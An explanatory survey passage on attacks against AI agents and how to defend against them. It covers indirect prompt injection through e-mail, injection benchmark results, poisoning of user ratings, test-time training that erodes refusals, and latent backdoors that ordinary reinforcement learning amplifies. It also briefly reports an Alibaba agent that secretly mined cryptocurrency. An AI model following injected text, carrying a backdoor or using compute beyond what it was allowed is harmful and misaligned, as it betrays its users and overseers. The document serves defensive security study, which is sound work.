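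Neither group's main experiments include Daze, and both defences rely on an assumption that may not hold against it. PolicyGuard needs recordings from a clean environment. If the developer's only simulator is the malicious one, the recordings may include triggered behaviour, which PolicyGuard would then treat as normal. Recording on a physical robot would avoid this, but 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps could take a long time.

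Plan2Cleanse needs a simulator and some measure of failure, but no clean data. Inside Daze's simulator, an agent that chooses the target action when the trigger appears loses almost no reward, because the simulator never carries that action out. A search for lost reward could therefore miss the backdoor if the simulator detected the trigger during the search. A second simulator from an unrelated source would help with both defences, since the target action would have its real consequences there.

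## Language model agents, the text they read and the feedback they learn from

The reinforcement learning agents most people now use are language models. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece, or token, at a time. It first learns to predict text from the internet and other sources. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers, and usually apply reinforcement learning last. In that stage, the model writes answers or works through tasks, and people or automatic checks score the results.

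A language model agent's observation is all the text in the model's input: the user's request, the conversation so far, and any files or web pages it has opened. Each action is a token. Some sequences of tokens form a tool call, a command that the surrounding software carries out, such as sending an e-mail. Developers normally freeze the weights before release, so a web page can change what the agent does but not what it has learned.

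An outsider can influence a language model agent by writing something that it will read. If the developers train the next version on ratings from the public, an outsider can also influence that version by rating the current agent's answers.

### Instructions hidden in an e-mail

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will read while working for someone else. The *System Card* (2026) for Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an e-mail with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages to the attacker. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same e-mail can go to a thousand inboxes.

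The attack is possible because a language model receives both the user's request and the contents of an e-mail as text, and only its training determines which text it obeys. By contrast, each of the traffic controller's sixteen inputs has a fixed meaning, so a false queue length can only misrepresent the length of a queue.

An attacker only needs to write a small part of what the agent observes, and anyone who can send an e-mail or publish a web page can do that. They don't need the model's weights. They don't need the reward function either, because their goal, such as obtaining a user's messages, is separate from what the developers rewarded, and they can tell whether the attack worked by whether the messages arrive.

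A perturbation budget, which limits how much an attacker may change the input, has little meaning for an agent that reads e-mail. The attacker can write as much as they like in their own e-mail but can't alter the user's request. The attack can also be carried out in practice by sending that e-mail, unlike an attack that changes the pixels inside an Atari player's software.

Deployed products have also had this weakness. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an indirect injection extract data without any action by the user.

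### How often injections succeeded in 2026

Gray Swan, a security company, runs a benchmark that it developed with AI companies and two government bodies, one British and one American. It contains 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from those people wrote for public competitions, keeping the ones that tended to work on several models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen. They are designed to make the agent do irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money.

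Anthropic reports that the probability of at least one success in 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 6.5% for the older Fable 5. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran with general filters against misuse but without their special protections against injection. Other companies' models may have had extra safeguards, so the comparison isn't exact.

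A fixed collection of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. When Opus 5 came out, the technology news site The Decoder reported results from an earlier round of the same benchmark. The figures after 15 attempts were 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. Both had more than doubled by September, when the results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The test had also changed in other ways, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

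Anthropic therefore also tests its models against Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. Shade needs feedback on whether each attack succeeded, but not access to the victim model's training reward. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models, which served as surrogates, and then ran it unchanged against newer ones. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding and 14 computer-use scenarios.

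A separate browser test used 110 environments with ten attempts in each. Its attacks came from tests on an older model, Opus 4.7.

Anthropic has two special safeguards. Probes inspect incoming text for injected instructions before the model acts on it, and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. The coding and computer-use tests used only the probes, while the browser test used both. Each cell below gives the share of attempts that succeeded without and then with these safeguards, for models that reason before answering:

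| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 9.3% / 2.1% | 9.7% / 2.4% | 2.7% / 0.4% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.9% / 12.8% | 86.9% / 34.1% | 90.9% / 18.2% | 19.5% / 15.8% |
| Computer use | 0.1% / 0.1% | 2.5% / 1.9% | 0.2% / 0.2% | 2.3% / 1.5% |
| Browser | 2.6% / 0% | 6.0% / 0.1% | 2.1% / 0% | 0.3% / 0% |

How well a model resists attacks depends heavily on the attacker's strength. Opus 5 resisted more than 97% of the original Shade's coding attacks but only 9% of the stronger version's. Even with the probes switched on, the stronger version succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

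Anthropic says the coding test deliberately favours the attacker, who practises on the same scenarios used in the test. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the victim has set up the agent, and repeated attempts may attract attention. But an attacker who sends one e-mail to a thousand people needs only a few of their agents to follow its instructions.

### A safeguard that let attacks through

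Most of the successful attacks on the Fable 5.1 product worked against an older model, Opus 4.8. When one of the product's filters detects possible cyber-attack material, it passes the request to Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful injection.

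Fable 5.1 might not have resisted all the attacks, because the filter may have sent the more dangerous ones elsewhere and left it with easier cases. But users get their answers from the whole product, and a filter against misuse appears to have made that product easier to attack. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

### Persistence, and results from other testers

VentureBeat reported similar tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

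If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 98% of the time. The lower figure after 200 attempts suggests that attacks never succeeded in some scenarios and succeeded easily in others. An average success rate can therefore hide a few very unsafe tasks.

According to Cross, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% in October 2026 for resisting indirect injection and 99.99% for resisting direct attempts to override its instructions. The first score means that about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic used different attacks, so their scores can't be ranked against each other.

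*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests models on longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested.

The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Prompt injection neither reads nor changes the model's reward, so even a low success rate shows that an attack is possible without access to the reward.

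### Ratings as a way into training

Prompt injection affects an agent only while the hidden text is in its context, but feedback can change the model's weights and so affect later users.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers. A reward model often learns to predict their judgements, much as in the *RAT* attack on robots, and its predictions serve as rewards. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the judgements. In both cases, someone who supplies judgements controls part of the learning signal.

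Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed in 2023 that poisoned human feedback could plant a universal jailbreak backdoor, a trigger that makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Later work attacked training methods both with and without a reward model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues point out in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) that most of this research changed only a model's style or planted particular triggers. Attacks on preference data also typically assumed that the attacker wrote both the question and the answer.

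In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel and colleagues investigated whether an ordinary user could teach a language model something false without writing its answers. The attacker chooses a prompt and upvotes or downvotes the model's response.

### Getting the model to write its own poison

Their main experiments used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), a method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes. For an answer y to a prompt x, let

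u = log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where π₀ is the model before tuning and π is the model now. If the answer has become twice as likely, u is 0.69. Training tries to reduce

1 − σ( f · β · (u − z) )

Here f is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets the scale, and z measures how far the model's answers have drifted in general. With β = 1 and z = 0, the loss for an upvoted answer starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.33 when the answer becomes twice as likely. The loss for a downvoted answer falls by the same amount when the answer becomes half as likely.

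The attacker can therefore upvote the false answer only if the model sometimes produces it. A prompt that always produces it isn't ideal, because the answer is already certain and training can't make it more likely.

A simplified calculation shows why a probability of one half works well for the attacker. Suppose the model chooses between a true and a false answer and gives the false one with probability p. The attacker can upvote the false answer a fraction p of the time, and each upvote pushes the model towards that answer in proportion to 1 − p. The average push is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01.

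Hillel and colleagues got models to give a false statement close to half the time by asking them to choose at random between it and a true one. GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, and Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model, gave it 47% of the time. Zephyr, the small model used for the main results, included it in 68% of its answers.

The attacker upvotes the false statement and downvotes the true one. In a stronger version, the prompt also contains the question the attacker wants the model to answer falsely for other people. This makes the model more likely to give the false answer when the question appears alone.

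### What a few hundred votes changed

In their usual experiment, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. They simulated the attacker's interactions and took the other ratings from a public dataset. They then tested the model without the attacker's prompt, both on questions with two possible answers and on open questions.

The first target was a fictional animal. In a two-choice test, Zephyr chose the answer affirming the animal's existence 5% of the time before the attack and 51% after it, or 65% with the stronger version. The attack also raised the rate at which Zephyr chose false financial news from 34% to 81%. Zephyr's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would probably not notice the attack.

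A model that guessed between two answers would choose the false one half the time. A rate of 51% therefore means the attack removed the model's tendency to choose the true answer without giving it a real tendency to choose the false one. The 65% and 81% results are stronger evidence that the model had learned something false.

The attack worked much less well for invented facts when the model was asked open questions. With datasets of up to 5,000 ratings, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the financial news, even when 40% of the ratings came from the attacker. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time.

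Bad coding habits were easier to teach. After the usual 200 poisoned ratings, the model left out a security check on internet connections in 60% of its programs for the targeted kind of task. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily reinforce something a model can already do than teach it a new fact. A software developer might also be more likely to overlook a missing check than an invented animal.

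The method also worked less well with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Hillel and colleagues report 11% for two-answer questions and 5% for open questions. They call the effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below KTO's 65%.

### Does the crowd drown out one user?

In the financial-news test, 100 poisoned ratings still produced a 73% success rate when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the total. Hillel and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the attacker's ratings all push in the same direction on one subject, while honest ratings mostly concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

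That explanation also suggests the attack would be less effective if many honest users asked about the same financial news and downvoted the false version, because their ratings would directly oppose the attacker's. An obscure topic would be safer for the attacker. The experiments don't establish what would happen in a service with far more ratings, or one that limits how much each account can contribute.

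The attack only matters if companies train on users' ratings. Hillel and colleagues write that providers periodically update their models with these ratings, and cite OpenAI's 2025 account of how GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, became sycophantic, or too eager to agree with people. That episode drew attention to what can happen when a company trains on user feedback, though it involved no attacker.

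Some companies may get the ratings from paid workers instead. Anthropic says it uses workers from data platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to break its models. A malicious worker would have the same kind of write access as a malicious user, although the company knows more about who its workers are.

The 2025 attack needs no access to the training code, the reward model or the weights. Like the classic attacks on rewards, it depends on the learning signal, but a company that trains on public ratings gives anyone with an account some access to that signal.

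### Rewards that an agent reads while it works

The transformer that Sasnauskas and colleagues attacked learns during deployment from a record of its past actions and rewards, without changing its weights. The record starts empty for each new task.

Suppose the agent chooses between two options, A and B, that earn average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5. An attacker subtracts 1 from 40% of A's recorded rewards, which lowers A's recorded average to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, below B's. An agent that relies on these records will switch to B, although the attacker has not changed its weights or the rewards the options actually earn.

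In these experiments, the attackers used a deployed agent's rewards to attack it. They could read the true rewards and replace some of them.

Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the agent to cope with such attacks. They first taught it to predict the best action from clean records. They then trained a separate attacker for each practice task, rewarding it for lowering the agent's true reward and penalising it for large changes. Meanwhile, the agent practised predicting the best action from the poisoned records.

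Under attack by a trained attacker, the agent did better than standard learning algorithms, including some built to tolerate false rewards. The protection also carried over to attackers that adapted to the agent's earlier behaviour and to tasks where actions have later consequences. The method requires practice tasks for which the developers already know the best actions, which is realistic for small decision problems but less so for an office assistant.

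### Models that update their weights for each request

Test-time training does change the weights during use. The model takes a few training steps on the user's request or on related examples, answers with the adjusted weights, and then returns to the original ones. This can improve performance on difficult reasoning tasks.

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, examined whether the adjustment also weakens a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The attacker here is the user, who wants help that the model would normally refuse. They tested three forms of training, which used:

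- only the harmful request itself
- a few examples in which a model begins to comply with other harmful requests
- the beginning of a compliant answer to the harmful request

For each of 50 harmful requests, the model produced ten answers. The table shows how often at least one was harmful, taking the best result for the attacker after one to ten training steps:

| Model | No update | Request only | Examples | Start of an answer |
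|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 2% | 78% | 96% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 8% | 94% | 92% |
| Average of all models tested | 4% | 17% | 95% | 93% |

Training on the request alone had little effect on the two larger models, but a user who could choose the training text overcame their refusals most of the time. A single example often weakened the refusals substantially. The attack also worked through a commercial fine-tuning service, where it cost less than two dollars and overcame the refusals of a model with 120 billion parameters.

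In these attacks, the model learns to make the attacker's text more likely, without using a reward. The attacker must control what the model learns from, so the attacks resemble attacks on training, except that they take place during use. In the standard design, the effect ends when the service restores the original weights, and the attack doesn't affect other users.

Some versions of test-time training use reinforcement learning. Antonelli and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Khattar and colleagues in which prompt injection during this kind of training strengthened a model's existing harmful tendencies. The attacker changed what the model learned through text in the prompt, without rewriting the rewards.

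The service provider can check for damage before the model answers. Antonelli and colleagues propose keeping a private set of harmful answers and measuring how likely the model is to produce them before and after the update. A large increase suggests that the update has weakened the model's refusals. The check detected their basic attacks with few false alarms, but they expect that an attacker who knew about it could probably get around it.

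### Ordinary training can strengthen an earlier backdoor

The rigged robot simulator planted a backdoor by making disobedience earn less under the developer's own reward function. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack on language models. The attacker plants a weak backdoor before reinforcement learning begins, then relies on the developer's training to strengthen it.

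The attacker first poisons some of the example answers used for fine-tuning. In the poisoned examples, the model sends the user's question to a server the attacker owns and uses the reply in its answer. After this fine-tuning, the model contacts the server at most 0.2% of the time, so a developer who samples a few hundred answers may see nothing unusual.

The developer then applies reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. The attacker has tampered with neither the questions nor the reward. The attacker's server gives correct answers, so whenever the model happens to contact it, the model is more likely to answer correctly and be rewarded. Training therefore makes the model more likely to contact the server.

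The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares several answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes eight answers, each worth 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Only one uses the server, and it is correct. Two of the other seven are also correct, so the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The answer that used the server is 0.625 above this average, while the other seven are on average about 0.09 below it. Training therefore favours using the server, although every reward is accurate.

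Lai and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen never contacted the server during the first 144 training steps, but by step 300 it did so on nearly every training question. Haiku's rate began to rise around step 40 and reached about 98%. On other kinds of questions, the rates were about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Haiku.

Accuracy on those other questions rose to about 30% for both models, so training would appear to be going well to a developer watching the scores. Meanwhile, each call to the server would give the attacker the user's question and any private information in it.

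A version with a trigger was harder to notice. The model learned to contact the server when a question contained a common instruction for multiple-choice tests. On questions outside the training data, the rate at which Qwen contacted the server rose from about 1% to 30% with the trigger and stayed at zero without it. Haiku's rates were about 73% with the trigger and 7% without it.

### From a server's answers to a lasting preference

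The server can also change what the model says when the model isn't contacting it. Lai and colleagues used a prompt injection during training: they had the server add a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers and ask the model to copy the recommendation. When the model did so, the algorithm reinforced its whole answer, including the advertisement.

Qwen's mentions of the advertised brand rose from 7% to 68% on 103 questions about which 3D printer to buy, while its mentions of the brand it had originally favoured fell from 64% to 21%. When the server supplied insecure code instead of advertisements, the rate of insecure code on new questions rose from 6% to 72%. The rate stayed at 2% for a model without the planted backdoor.

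Haiku identified the advertisement as an attempt at promotion and refused to copy it. Its safety training blocked this way of shaping its behaviour, but it still sent questions to the server. An outside source of correct answers may look like a useful tool and so raise less suspicion than a request to advertise a product.

### What the attacker must already have

The attacker can't see or change the reward function, the questions used for reinforcement learning, or the training software. But the attack depends on several other conditions:

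- The attacker can poison an earlier training stage or tamper with the model that the developer starts from.
- The model can reach the internet during reinforcement learning, and the attacker's server stays available.
- The server's answers earn more reward than the model's own answers.
- The developer uses a public dataset, and its questions partly resemble those in the poisoned examples.
- The planted behaviour is strong enough for training to find and reinforce it.

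When only 2% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, the same 600 steps of reinforcement learning did not strengthen the version without a trigger. The version with a trigger needed substantially fewer poisoned examples.

The server's advantage may also be harder to maintain against the best models. In these experiments, the server looked up answers in public datasets and, when it couldn't find one, used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was better at the tasks than either target. Lai and colleagues expect the stored answers to be enough against a stronger target, but they didn't test that.

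The attacker doesn't need to know the exact reward. They only need to guess that correct answers earn more than wrong ones, which is easy for mathematics or multiple-choice tests. For a task such as writing a tactful letter, the attacker might not know what the developers reward, and a public answer key wouldn't help.

Ordinary safety filters missed the behaviour. Llama Guard, a filter for harmful text, flagged 13 of 409 sampled answers, but none of those 13 had contacted the server. A language model acting as a general auditor did little better, since only one of its 22 alarms was correct. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably catch them.

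Developers have missed strange network activity during training before. Lai and colleagues describe an agent called ROME, developed at Alibaba, that opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The training monitors did not detect this, but a cloud firewall did. A firewall that allowed only approved addresses would also stop a model from reaching the attacker's server, and without the server's answers, training would not strengthen the backdoor.

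## Who could carry out each attack

The attack that strengthens a language model's backdoor needs no access to the reward, but few people could carry it out, because someone first has to poison the model's earlier training. Anyone can send an e-mail with a hidden instruction. The table compares the main attacks by what the attacker has to observe and change, and when:

| Case | Attacker reads | Attacker writes | When, and for how long | Does the effect on the policy last? |
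|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari players | frames, and the weights of the policy or a surrogate | the numbers entering the network | in use, on some or all frames | no |
| Simulated robots, strongest attacks | true state, rewards or visible failures, sometimes weights | sensor readings | in use, at every step, after long practice | no |
| Traffic signal | nothing, or one road's queues and the lights | queue reports from one road | in use, for as long as the disruption is to last | no |
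| Go programs | the board, and the network's outputs while preparing | legal moves | in use, for one game | no |
| Reward poisoning | the agent's actions and the rough size of rewards | rewards, or their timing | in training, often on a fraction of steps | yes, until enough training on true rewards |
| Rigged simulator | the agent's actions | observations and the effects of actions, later the trigger | in training, on a few per cent of steps, then briefly in use | yes |
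| Hidden instructions to a language model | only whether it worked | one text the agent will read | in use, while the text is in the agent's context | no |
| Ratings of a language model | the model's answers | votes on them | between releases, a few hundred votes | yes |

The last column covers only the policy, but an attack can have other effects that remain after it stops. For example, a robot that has driven into a ditch stays there, and an agent can't take back messages it has forwarded.

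### Categories from NIST and MITRE

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), lists six attacker capabilities for predictive AI, such as classifiers. An attacker may control the training data, the model, the test data or the source code, or may be able to send the model queries. The sixth, "label limit", marks attackers who can't change the labels on training examples. For generative AI, the taxonomy lists four capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model, query access, and control of resources such as web pages that the model will read. The hidden e-mail is an example of resource control.

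Reinforcement learning fits these categories less neatly. A label gives the right answer for an example, whereas a reward only scores what the agent did, so poisoning rewards isn't quite the same as changing labels. Rathbun and colleagues built a rigged simulator that changes neither stored examples nor rewards. The closest category is control of the source code, which Vassilev and colleagues extend to third-party libraries. A Go opponent fits worst, because control of the test data means adding perturbations to an input, and the opponent only plays legal moves.

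The usual defences are also harder to apply to reinforcement learning agents. Behzadan and Munir point out that defenders of ordinary classifiers have mostly looked for poisoning by checking for shifts in the training data. But a reinforcement learning agent's data shift as it explores, even without an attack.

*ATLAS* (2020) is a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems by the US research organisation MITRE. It covers four kinds of access to a model: full knowledge of its internals, an interface for sending it inputs, a product that uses it, and the physical environment where it collects its data. MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique. A technique is "realized" if real attackers have used it and, roughly, "demonstrated" if it has worked only in tests on realistic systems. In the July 2026 version, access through an interface or a product is "realized", while full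 access and physical access are "demonstrated".

None of the four covers access to rewards. *ATLAS* is strongest on prompt injection, tampering with training or suppliers, and abuse of trust between agents, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026). The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) adds that *ATLAS* relies on documented attacks rather than possible future ones. That would leave out much of the research on attacks on reinforcement learning agents, since most of those attacks have happened only in simulation.

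### Road users, bystanders and opponents

People near a junction or a robot can change part of what the agent perceives. At the simulated junction, an attacker who always reported the longest possible queue did at least as much damage as one who had studied the controller. An attacker at the roadside also needs credentials, however. Saleh and colleagues explain that one set is enough for a compromised device that reports the total for its road, while a transmitter that invents individual vehicles may need several false identities. They don't claim that one authenticated vehicle could pose as ten.

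A bystander can also attack an agent by moving objects in its environment. Behzadan and Munir cite one of their earlier experiments, in which rearranging obstacles on a road changed a simulated driving agent's path.

The best-documented case of deceiving a system through its camera involves face recognition, which isn't reinforcement learning. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of others to claim unemployment benefits. According to US prosecutors, one man later got fake driving licences past the service by wearing different wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

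Real attackers seem to prefer simple methods. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent sites had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that someone had altered to mislead it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing perturbations. MITRE likewise grades manual changes to inputs as "realized" and gradient methods only as "demonstrated". A developer who tests an agent only against gradient attacks could miss the attacks people are most likely to try.

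People have already used one attack on reinforcement learning agents, the ring strategy, outside the laboratory. They beat several Go programs with it, and they only needed to play a game against each one.

### People who write for a language model, and people who rate it

Anyone who can put text where a language model agent will read it can attempt a prompt injection. The strongest automated attacks in Anthropic's 2026 coding tests still succeeded often. MITRE grades crafting malicious prompts as "realized" and records a theft of private user data through a poisoned tool server, a program that agents connect to for extra functions. A tool supplier can therefore attack an agent just as someone sending an e-mail can, and users often trust the supplier more.

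Hillel and colleagues found that users who rate answers can teach a model bad habits if the developer trains on their votes. The GPT-4o episode showed that such votes can change a deployed model, but it involved no attacker.

There are real cases of outsiders poisoning systems that learned from the public, though these systems learned from examples and not from rewards. Vassilev and colleagues describe three:

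- Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it in less than a day, after users had poisoned it.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of e-mails to mislead Gmail's spam filter as it learned.
- On VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software, someone submitted many near-copies of one type of ransomware so that the service would misclassify that type.

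The same taxonomy describes poisoning as difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires control over training. The three cases are consistent with this, since in each the developers had given the public some of that control by updating the system with whatever people sent.

### Someone on the network, and someone with the weights

An intruder on the network between a sensor and an agent can read observations and replace them before they reach the agent. Andam and colleagues compare their Misalign attacker, who makes members of a team perceive conflicting things, to such a man-in-the-middle attacker. Encryption and digital signatures stop a stranger from altering messages, but Saleh and colleagues note that an attacker with stolen credentials can sign false ones. Such theft is common enough in other settings that MITRE grades the abuse of valid accounts as "realized". If an agent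 is still learning and its rewards travel over the same network, the intruder may be able to delay or change the rewards too.

Someone with the weights can compute the gradient attacks that misled every kind of Atari agent Huang and colleagues tested. If the weights are public, anyone can do this. The buyer of a robot owns a copy of its policy, though extracting it may be hard. An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate model instead. Researchers got past an e-mail filter from the security company Proofpoint this way, but Vassilev and colleagues class this as a demonstration, not an attack in the wild.

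An attacker who has the agent's weights still needs a way to change its inputs. At the junction, the weights added almost nothing for an attacker who could only send false reports. They are more useful for preparing an attack in private. MITRE notes that an attacker can test an attack once on an offline copy and then use it against many devices running the same model.

### Suppliers, annotators and insiders

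A supplier can plant a backdoor through a rigged simulator without access to the reward function, and developers rely heavily on suppliers. Rathbun and colleagues mention cloud computing services and outside simulators.

A malicious simulator would reach its victims the way other malicious software does. In December 2022, according to MITRE, attackers published a harmful package under the name of a component used by test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The incident shows that AI developers install compromised packages, but it isn't evidence that any policy was backdoored. MITRE also describes a "rug pull", in which the attacker publishes a harmless package and replaces it with a malicious one once enough people use it. A developer who carefully inspected a simulator before the replacement could therefore find nothing wrong.

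Some datasets have a similar weakness because they are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the domains and put new material there.

Paid annotators can alter the learning signal through the labels they are hired to provide. MITRE warns that an attacker can poison a company's private dataset through an outside labelling service. MITRE grades supply-chain attacks on data as "realized", but that grade also covers attacks that don't involve labelling.

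An insider at the developer may be able to reach the reward code, the training data and the finished weights. Someone with that much access could replace the policy directly. Poisoning the rewards makes more sense for an insider who wants the result to look like an accidental training failure.

### Is a sensor any easier to reach than a reward?

Many attacks on inputs assume access that seems as hard to get as access to rewards. Andam and colleagues say that they study how to generate harmful perturbations and leave aside how an attacker could inject them. The attacks on the Atari players, the simulated walkers and Fan and colleagues' wheeled robot all changed numbers as they were passed to the policy.

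In a real robot, those numbers may never leave the onboard computer. An attacker who can change them there can probably also change the motor commands, and so has little need for a carefully computed perturbation, except perhaps to avoid detection.

The objection is largely correct for this kind of digital access. During training, the program that produces the observations may run on the same machine as the one that computes the rewards, so a break-in could expose both. After deployment, a frozen agent has no reward for the intruder to alter, but that doesn't make the break-in any easier.

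The objection doesn't hold for physical and public channels, because the agent needs them to be useful. A robot has to see the room, and an assistant has to read the mail. A developer can compute rewards in private code but can't keep the agent's surroundings private in the same way.

Attacks through these channels are usually weaker than digital ones. The MITRE *ATLAS* entry *Physical Environment Access* refers to "modified versions of attacks designed for digital access". They are modified partly because a printed pattern or sticker has to work from different distances and angles and in different light.

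The traffic signal example gives a rough idea of how much weaker an attack is without full digital control of the inputs. An attacker who knew the agent's weights but could only add vehicles on one road caused 23% as much extra waiting as one who knew the weights and had full digital control. One junction isn't enough to establish a general ratio, but results from attackers with full digital control are clearly not good estimates of what a bystander could do.

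Research on traffic signals has partly moved in this direction. Of the seven earlier attacks that Saleh and colleagues compare with their own, three change the controller's internal state or its reward. The other four send false information that an attacker could transmit in practice, but they require several coordinated vehicles or false identities.

Rewards aren't always private. Public ratings are one exception, and Behzadan and Munir describe another, in which a car learns while driving and uses satellite navigation to compute its reward from its distance to the destination. Someone outside the car can change that reward by broadcasting false navigation signals, without changing the reward code. The developer of a system that is still learning therefore has to consider who can influence the measurements used to compute the reward, as well as who can edit the reward itself.

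### What a defender can do with this

Behzadan and Munir say developers should keep the reward function confidential, along with the training algorithm and the policy. Keeping the reward secret does give some protection. After robust training, simulated robots performed much better under attacks that didn't use the reward than under attacks that did. Secrecy also helps when outsiders couldn't guess the agent's goal, as with some trading programs.

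An attacker can often manage with a visible failure, a copy of the agent's behaviour or the rules of the game. Someone who only wants a green traffic light or a stranger's e-mails has no use for the reward. A developer may as well keep the reward function private if that takes little effort, but secrecy shouldn't count as a defence against false inputs.

Inputs need their own checks because a signature verifies who sent a report, not whether it is true. Saleh and colleagues suggest comparing reports from different roads and rejecting queues that grow faster than physically possible. A lane can carry roughly one vehicle every two seconds, so a queue shouldn't grow by more than about five vehicles in ten seconds. That rule would catch ten vehicles appearing at once, but an attacker who knew the rule could avoid detection by adding five vehicles, waiting ten seconds and adding five more.

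For this reason, they want researchers to test such checks against attackers who adapt. It might also help to watch what happens when the light turns green, since fake vehicles never drive away and a camera past the junction would not count them.

Other defences have failed, which is a reason for caution. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which researchers designed an attack for each of 13 published defences and got around all of them. They also advise developers to treat AI models as untrusted parts of a larger system and to limit the harm a manipulated output can do. For example, an office assistant could need a person's approval before it sends money, and a robot could have a brake that doesn't depend on its policy.

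Developers should record where their feedback and simulators come from. A developer who records which account submitted each rating can limit how much one person contributes and remove that person's ratings later. The taxonomy describes poison forensics, which traces a deployed model's failure back to the training examples responsible, but this can identify the attacker only if someone recorded who supplied those examples.

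The publisher of data or software can post a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, so that the developer can check whether anyone altered the download on the way. A hash does not protect against a dishonest publisher, so a second, unrelated simulator is a better test for a simulator that its own author rigged.

### A robot for the warehouse

Suppose a company buys fifty identical robots to carry shelves. The supplier trained the robots' policy in another firm's simulator, using a private reward for quick deliveries without collisions. Each robot steers using a camera and position signals sent over the warehouse's wireless network. The weights stay fixed between updates, but twice a year the supplier retrains the policy, partly on warehouse staff's ratings of completed trips.

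| Person | What they can change | What they could try | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker or visitor | what the camera sees | confuse the robot with objects, or show it a trigger that someone else planted | while the object is there |
| Intruder on the wireless network | the robots' reported positions | make the robots disagree about where things are | while the intruder is connected |
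| Someone with a stolen robot | nothing on the other robots | extract the weights and prepare attacks that work on all fifty | until the policy changes |
| Staff who rate trips | part of the learning signal | reward bad habits | from the next update until a later one corrects it |
| Author of the simulator | observations and the effects of actions in training | plant a backdoor | until the supplier replaces the policy |
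| Employee of the supplier | possibly rewards, data and weights | any of the training attacks | until someone finds it |

Only the last three can affect what the robots learn, and two of them work for other companies. The buyer can't watch them and may not even know who wrote the simulator.

An intruder on the network is a more practical worry, and could try the attacks that Andam and colleagues tested on simulated warehouse robots. A speed check would help. If a robot can travel at 2 metres per second and receives its position ten times a second, it can move at most 0.2 metres between updates, so the software can reject a jump of a metre. An attacker could still shift the reported position by 0.2 metres per update, making it a metre off after half a second. Comparing the reported position with the turning of the wheels would expose this, unless the attacker has broken into the robot itself.

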